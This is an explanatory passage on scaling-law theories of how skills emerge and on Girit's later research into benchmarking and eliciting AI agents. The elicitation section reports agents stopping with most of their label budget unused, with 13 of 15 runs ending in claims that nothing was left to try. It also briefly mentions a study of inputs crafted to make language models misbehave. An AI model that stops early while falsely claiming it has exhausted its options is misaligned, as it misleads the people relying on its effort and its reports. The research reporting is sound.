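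These are only ratios, so a forecast also needs a reference skill. Suppose experiments showed that a skill used on one token in 10 million appears at 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text, which would contain about 20,000 examples of it. A skill used on one token in a billion is 100 times as rare, so it should appear at about 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. A model with enough parameters but too little data, or the reverse, would not learn it.

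If the frequency estimate is off by a factor of ten, the predicted amount of data is off by a factor of ten and the predicted model size by a factor of 8.4. The rule can be off even when the frequencies are known exactly. On multitask sparse parity, learning time grew more slowly with rarity than the theory assumes, so a subtask 100 times as rare would take about 42 times as many steps, rather than the predicted 100 times.

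Nobody yet knows how to measure these frequencies from a corpus alone. Searching for sums like "2534 + 7261 =" would find some uses of addition, but it would miss the total at the bottom of an invoice. It would also count sums that the model could complete from memory. A skill's frequency depends on how many tokens a model would predict better if it had the skill, which can't be seen in the text. Methods such as QDG avoid this problem by looking inside a trained model, but they can only find skills that the model already has, and forecasting requires the frequency of a skill that no available model has learned.

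Most abilities that people want to forecast are also much broader than a single quantum. Writing a working program might draw on thousands of skills, and if all of them are necessary, the rarest determines the scale at which the ability appears. Skills can also depend on each other, as in the combined puzzles from *On the creation of narrow AI*, so a common skill may appear late because it builds on a rare one. The threshold also depends on the data. Wei and colleagues note that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale, and in the Qwen experiment a larger share of MMLU questions had much the same effect as a larger model.

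The closest work to such a forecast uses artificial data, where the frequencies are known. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) represents each skill in multitask sparse parity by its own independent mathematical function. This makes the learning equations solvable, and the solution includes the constants in front of the power laws, which Michaud and colleagues' schematic derivation leaves open. These constants are needed to calculate a definite amount of data rather than a ratio such as "twice the data". The researchers compared the model's predictions of when skills emerge with experiments on the same dataset. The model doesn't provide a way to measure frequencies in language.

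Another approach does not use frequencies. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model directly on a task can make the ability emerge at a smaller scale. This suggests that some smaller models have the capacity for the skill but were trained on too few examples of it, which fits the quantization model's distinction between capacity and data. This approach may be more practical for forecasting, since it requires only examples of the task.

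### Could the power law come from the structure of data?

Michaud and colleagues assume that use frequencies follow a power law and take α from measurements. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive both the power law and α from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Brill treats all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions and links two neighbouring points if the same function would work for both. Each cluster is a set of inputs that one function can handle, and learning that function amounts to learning a quantum.

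With few links, every cluster is small, but with many, one giant cluster spans the grid. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions, so the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to k^−2. A cluster's contribution to the loss is roughly proportional to its size, so α + 1 = 2 and α = 1. The predicted exponents are therefore 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data.

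Measured exponents are lower than the theory predicts. Brill cites a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models that gives about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and suggests that language models may scale less efficiently than the theory allows. Alternatively, a network's real capacity may grow more slowly than its parameter count. If capacity grows with the network's width, the predicted parameter exponent drops to about 0.39, close to the measured value, but Brill presents this as a conjecture.

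The Chinchilla value is also about four times the 0.083 from Pythia. Some of the difference may come from the fitting, since the Chinchilla formula includes a constant for loss that scaling cannot remove, and a fit without such a constant gives a smaller exponent. Halving the excess loss takes about 7 times the parameters with an exponent of 0.35, compared with 4,200 times with 0.083. The choice of exponent matters much less for the forecasting rule, where a skill half as frequent would need about 1.7 times the parameters instead of 1.9.

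Brill's theory also differs in how networks learn quanta. Each cluster's function is smooth, and a network can approximate it more or less finely, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. A network's capacity is best used when each additional unit is allocated wherever it reduces the loss most. Capacity goes first to the largest cluster, then also to the second largest once the gains from the first shrink, and so on. A larger network thus starts on new clusters while still refining the old ones, learning many quanta gradually and in parallel.

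This would explain why most tokens in Pythia improve gradually, without assuming that each depends on many hidden quanta. However, it explains emergence less well. Performance can still improve suddenly at the size where some of the network's capacity first goes to a cluster, but Brill expects that even monogenic predictions might show no noticeable jump. If so, researchers could not tell from a smooth curve whether a prediction is monogenic or polygenic.

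When one giant cluster dominates, Brill's theory reduces to Sharma and Kaplan's, so the two rival explanations would apply to different kinds of data. Brill thinks language data probably forms many separate clusters, because it covers so many different tasks. He argues that data would be near the threshold because people choose datasets worth learning from, but nothing in the theory requires this. Data far below the threshold looks almost random, and learning from data far above it is very inefficient.

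The experiments tested the mathematics more than the application to language. Brill simulated clusters at the threshold and fitted them with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts each value from the closest known example. Across 50 random datasets, the loss matched the predicted scaling well. But Brill designed the simulated data to satisfy the theory's assumptions, gave the method each point's cluster, and did not use a neural network. Nobody has yet shown that real text has this cluster structure.

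### What a sudden speed-up would mean

The theory can also help in judging a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a developer tests each new language model on the same sample of the company's code, and the excess loss begins to fall seven times as fast as before. If resources grow at a steady rate, a power law predicts the same percentage decline every year.

The quantization model relates loss to resources, so it gives no reason to expect progress to speed up by itself. If the exponent is fixed, loss can fall seven times as fast in percentage terms only if the annual growth factor for resources is raised to the seventh power. A developer that had been tripling its effective resources every year would have to multiply them by about 2,200 (3^7) each year instead, which more hardware alone could hardly achieve.

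Better training methods could explain part of the change. In the quantization model, they would reduce the number of parameters or examples that each skill requires, which has the same effect as a larger network or more data. But a single improvement of this kind lowers the loss only once, so a sustained acceleration would need a steady series of them. The model does not predict how quickly researchers, or AI systems doing research, find such improvements.

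Another possible explanation is the choice of test text. The theory derives a power law for the average loss over the whole training distribution, and a company's own code is a small and unusual part of that distribution. If the developer trained its newer models on more code, the skills that code requires would become more frequent, and the models would learn them sooner. The loss on code could then fall quickly while the loss on other text followed its old trend. A group of coding skills with similar frequencies could also produce a temporary burst of progress. The theory is consistent with all of these explanations and gives no reason to prefer one. Measuring the same models on a broad, fixed sample of text would help distinguish them, because training on more code should reduce the loss mainly on code, while better training methods should reduce it on most kinds of text.

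## Girit's later research, from interpretability to measuring AI agents

Since the 2023 paper, Girit has mostly worked on measuring what AI agents can do and on getting them to do more. An agent is a language model that works in many steps and can use tools, for example to search files or run code. The quantization model is about loss, but someone who gives work to an agent wants to know which tasks it will complete.

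Two smaller projects were closer to the study of how networks learn. In a 2024 workshop paper, Girit and Kaivalya Hariharan found structure and recurring patterns in inputs designed to make language models misbehave. With Suhas Kotha, Tanishq Kumar and others, Girit also studied artificial tasks on which networks trained faster when the data was less varied, apparently because memorising examples helped them reach a general solution. The quantization model does not account for this effect, because it includes the number of training examples that involve a skill but not how much those examples differ. Girit's site, uzpg, lists the study as "In Submission".

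### Breakpoint

Some bugs affect only one function, a named block of code. To fix others, a programmer has to understand how code in many parts of a program works together. Most coding benchmarks tested the simpler kind of repair, using tasks collected by hand. In *Breakpoint* (2025), Hariharan, Girit and colleagues instead generated tasks automatically by damaging working programs. Hariharan and Girit are joint first authors, listed in random order.

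They took 30 popular Python projects that passed all their tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. They then damaged each project so that at least five tests failed. An agent succeeded if it got every test to pass again. Because the original code worked, every task has a solution and nobody has to write an answer key.

In some of the 930 tasks, the researchers deleted the body of a function and told the agent which one to rewrite. In others, OpenAI's o4-mini model inserted a subtle bug, and the agent had to find and repair it. The hardest tasks had several bugs, in functions that call each other directly or through a few others.

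The researchers measured local complexity mainly by the number of lines in the damaged function. For its role in the whole program, they used harmonic centrality:

H(f) = the sum of 1/dist(f′, f) over all other functions f′,

where dist(f′, f) is the number of calls in the shortest chain from f′ to f. If three functions call f directly and four more reach it through one of those three, its centrality is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 5.

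The best models solved up to 55% of the easiest tasks and none of those with four simultaneous bugs. The models included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, so these rates describe agents of 2025 and can't be used to judge current ones. The drop to zero also comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, an effect Schaeffer and colleagues found with arithmetic. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing each bug independently would fix all four less than 1% of the time.

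When the agent knew which function to rewrite, it was more likely to fail on longer and more central functions. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with about 55% lower odds of success, and the same increase in centrality with about 20% lower odds. A 50% chance of success would fall to 31% for length and 44% for centrality. But the two measures overlap a lot, so adding centrality to length improves the prediction only slightly. On a standard measure of fit, length alone scored 0.216, centrality alone 0.183, and both together 0.221.

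Neither measure clearly predicted success when the agent had to find the bug. Much of the difficulty was in finding it, since agents completed 59% to 92% of the repairs, depending on the model, once they had identified a damaged function.

The measures were more useful for comparing kinds of improvement. The tasks that o4-mini solved involved longer functions than those GPT-4o solved, but not more central ones. Hariharan and colleagues infer that training models to reason mainly improved local reasoning. Giving o4-mini four times as many tool calls and submissions helped it most with central functions. Most of the benefit of test feedback came after the first failed attempt.

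The comparison with people is based on little data. The researchers solved eight ordinary tasks themselves, taking 4 to 30 minutes on each, and estimated from two of the hardest tasks that the hardest would take several hours. They also note that tests can miss subtle errors, and that repairing a program doesn't involve the skills needed to design one.

### Forecasting with time horizons

Breakpoint looked for properties of a task that predict whether an agent will fail. The best-known forecasts of AI progress rely on a single property, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts.

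As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If h is the time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With β = 1, it would be 20% for a task four times as long as the horizon. By extending the trend in h, forecasters estimate when agents will be able to do work that takes people weeks or months.

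In May 2026 Girit published two posts on LessWrong, under the username zef, about the weaknesses of this method. The first, *Benchmarking Real Work*, also appears on Rowan Huang's profile, so he and Girit probably wrote it together. The post argues that benchmarks contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, where the goal is unclear or success is hard to check. Long software projects probably involve more fuzzy work than short ones, but benchmark designers tend to leave it out because it is expensive to grade.

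Models also seem to do best when they can check their own progress, and developers can easily train them on such tasks. A benchmark made up of these tasks will therefore tend to overestimate how well models handle real work. One of the time horizon paper's main authors made much the same point in a January 2026 note for METR, arguing that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, so it is hard to build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate what models can do.

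METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives some direct evidence for this. It covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Much of that code would have passed an automatic test.

Girit and Huang propose collecting fuzzy tasks from ordinary work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what the job should achieve. An AI model then turns the notes and the finished work into a full task description and a set of grading conditions. The engineer has just done the job, so they can quickly judge whether an agent's version is as good. If each judgement takes 5% of the time the job took, 20 judgements take as long as the job itself.

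One difficulty with the plan is that the agent may get an easier task than the engineer did, because someone who writes the full description after solving the problem has already settled many of the questions that made it fuzzy. Girit and Huang acknowledge that strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade. They suggest testing the skills involved indirectly, through large projects that have a clear goal but require an agent to set priorities along the way.

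### Four criteria, and cost as an alternative

The second post sets out four criteria for a task property that forecasters could use:

- Measurable: people can measure or estimate it before any AI can do the task.
- Interpretable: people have a feel for its value on real jobs that nobody has measured.
- Stable: the trend over time is regular enough to extend.
- Sufficient: it explains most of what makes a task hard.

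Human time does well on the first three, though it is getting harder to measure as tasks get longer. Girit's main doubt concerns sufficiency, which he expresses as

true difficulty = f(human time) + ε,

where f is some function and ε is a small remainder. If human time were sufficient, a fuzzy two-hour task would be about as hard for an agent as a clear one, and it wouldn't matter which two-hour tasks a benchmark included.

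METR's own data suggest that the remainder isn't small. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain why it always solved some of these tasks and never solved others.

The function f is not simple either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes a straight-line forecast less reliable, but it doesn't show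 that human time is insufficient, since f can have any shape.

Girit suggests recording several properties of each task, including its value and how much help a person gave the AI. He prefers the combined cost of human and AI labour to time horizons as the headline measure. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends six hours on a task and uses $40 worth of AI, the task costs $640. Measuring cost lets participants work with AI as they normally would, whereas METR's method requires people willing to do long software tasks without it. Cost also accounts for differences in skill and work shared among several people.

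Girit cautions that AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. If a better model lets the same engineer finish in one hour with $20 of AI, the cost falls to $120, though the task is no easier. Adjusting for prices would not fully fix this, because people also change how they divide the work. He therefore recommends keeping separate sets of tasks for different periods, such as one for the second quarter of 2026 and another for early 2027. That would avoid misleading comparisons but break up the long, continuous trend that makes time horizons useful for forecasting.

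Girit also presents no data showing that cost predicts success better than time does. His own example of an insufficient measure is a reason for caution, because in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid had little to do with whether models succeeded. Payment is not the same as labour cost, but METR's January note treats it as a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours and does not explain the result.

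### METR's November 2026 update

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results from a harder set of tasks. Its earlier results had shown time horizons doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

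The update also includes work that requires judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Girit and Huang had predicted this gap, but the agreement isn't fully independent, since Megan Kinniment commented on both of Girit's posts and Huang contributed to the update.

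Staff at the research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when they tested models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular office tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) later tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These tasks also required models to gather background information and use various tools, so fuzziness may not be the only reason for the shortfall.

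The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap stays constant. Suppose time horizons on fuzzy work are a tenth as long as on checkable work but double at the same rate. Closing a tenfold gap takes about 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, fuzzy work would lag by only about 13 months. If longer jobs are also fuzzier, as Girit and Huang believe, the lag would grow as horizons lengthen, and the published trend would overstate both how long horizons are and how fast they grow.

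The trend holds up well against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it under several assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the check used METR's existing tasks, so it can't show the effect of fuzzy tasks that METR never included.

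### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

Long, realistic tasks are also poorly suited to experiments on how agents behave, because each run is expensive and the same agent may do well once and badly the next time. In June 2026 Girit's company, Fulcrum, published a cheaper alternative in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. The agent has to use a limited number of scores to work out what a hidden judge scores highly.

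In the published version, the judge is a language model that grades poems by a secret list of criteria, such as features of Milton's style. The agent writes instructions for another model, which produces poems on various topics. The judge scores them, and each score uses one "label" from the agent's budget. The agent can then revise its instructions and try again. Its final result depends on poems about topics it has not practised on.

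Some judges give lower scores than others, so Fulcrum puts all the scores on a common scale. Zero is the average score without guidance, and 1 is the average score when the instructions come from a model that can see the criteria. If those averages were 3 and 8, a score of 5 would become 0.4. A score above 1 is possible because seeing the criteria doesn't guarantee the best instructions.

Results improved fairly smoothly as the budget grew, but agents often stopped with many labels left. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best on small budgets but did not improve at the largest one, where it matched the older Opus 4.6.

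The agent gets a numerical score after every attempt and can keep trying to raise it, so the task is better defined than the judge's hidden taste makes it seem. Girit and Huang say models do unusually well on tasks of this kind, so success here may not carry over to work without such feedback.

### Getting more from the same model

Girit then led a study of elicitation, which means changing prompts, tools or procedures to improve a model's performance without retraining it. Hariharan, Huang and Leni Shor advised him. The main experiments used Opus 4.6 as both the agent and the judge, with five sets of hidden criteria and budgets of up to 10,000 labels. Girit distinguished how much an agent improved per label from how much of its budget it used.

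One change was a general prompt that assured the agent it could learn the judge's preferences and reach nearly perfect scores, and advised it to test varied ideas and compare the results carefully. Agents with this prompt did not use more labels, but they learned more from each one. The assurance alone raised the score of another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 labels.

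Getting agents to use more of their budget was harder. When Girit's set-up replied to every submission by telling the agent to work harder, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent claiming there was nothing left to try. On average, more than half the budget was unused. When the agent had to use 95% of its labels before finishing, it wasted many of them by rescoring the same instructions in large batches.

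Replacing the agent each time it submitted its instructions worked better. The new agent received the earlier results and a short summary, but not the long record of the previous agent's work. Together with the general prompt, these handoffs roughly doubled the score at every budget. They also helped when agents already used nearly all their labels. At 1,000 labels, agents produced about 2.4 times as much text while working under methods that regularly shortened or cleared the record, which suggests that they analysed each result more thoroughly. Other ideas failed, including a manager agent that divided the budget among assistants and a long prompt urging the agent to try hard.

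Girit concludes that current models can do far more than they show, especially on tasks that are hard to verify. The experiments show that testing a model in a default set-up can badly underestimate its abilities, but they don't establish the broader claim. They cover one family of tasks and five judges, all with numerical feedback, and they come from a company that builds tools for managing agents.

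The most effective prompt also included useful information, namely that scores around 9 were possible and that a score of 4 was far from the best. Someone working on an open research problem usually doesn't know what is possible, and telling an agent that an impossible task is possible could waste money. Part of the improvement from handoffs also came from extra computation, though the default agents had stopped before using all the computation available to them.

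Poor elicitation makes models look weaker than they are, while a lack of fuzzy tasks makes them look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Girit's doubling is relative to a default set-up, whereas METR already chooses and adjusts an agent's set-up on a small group of practice tasks before each evaluation. His methods would therefore probably raise METR's published time horizons by less, but nobody has tested them on METR's tasks.
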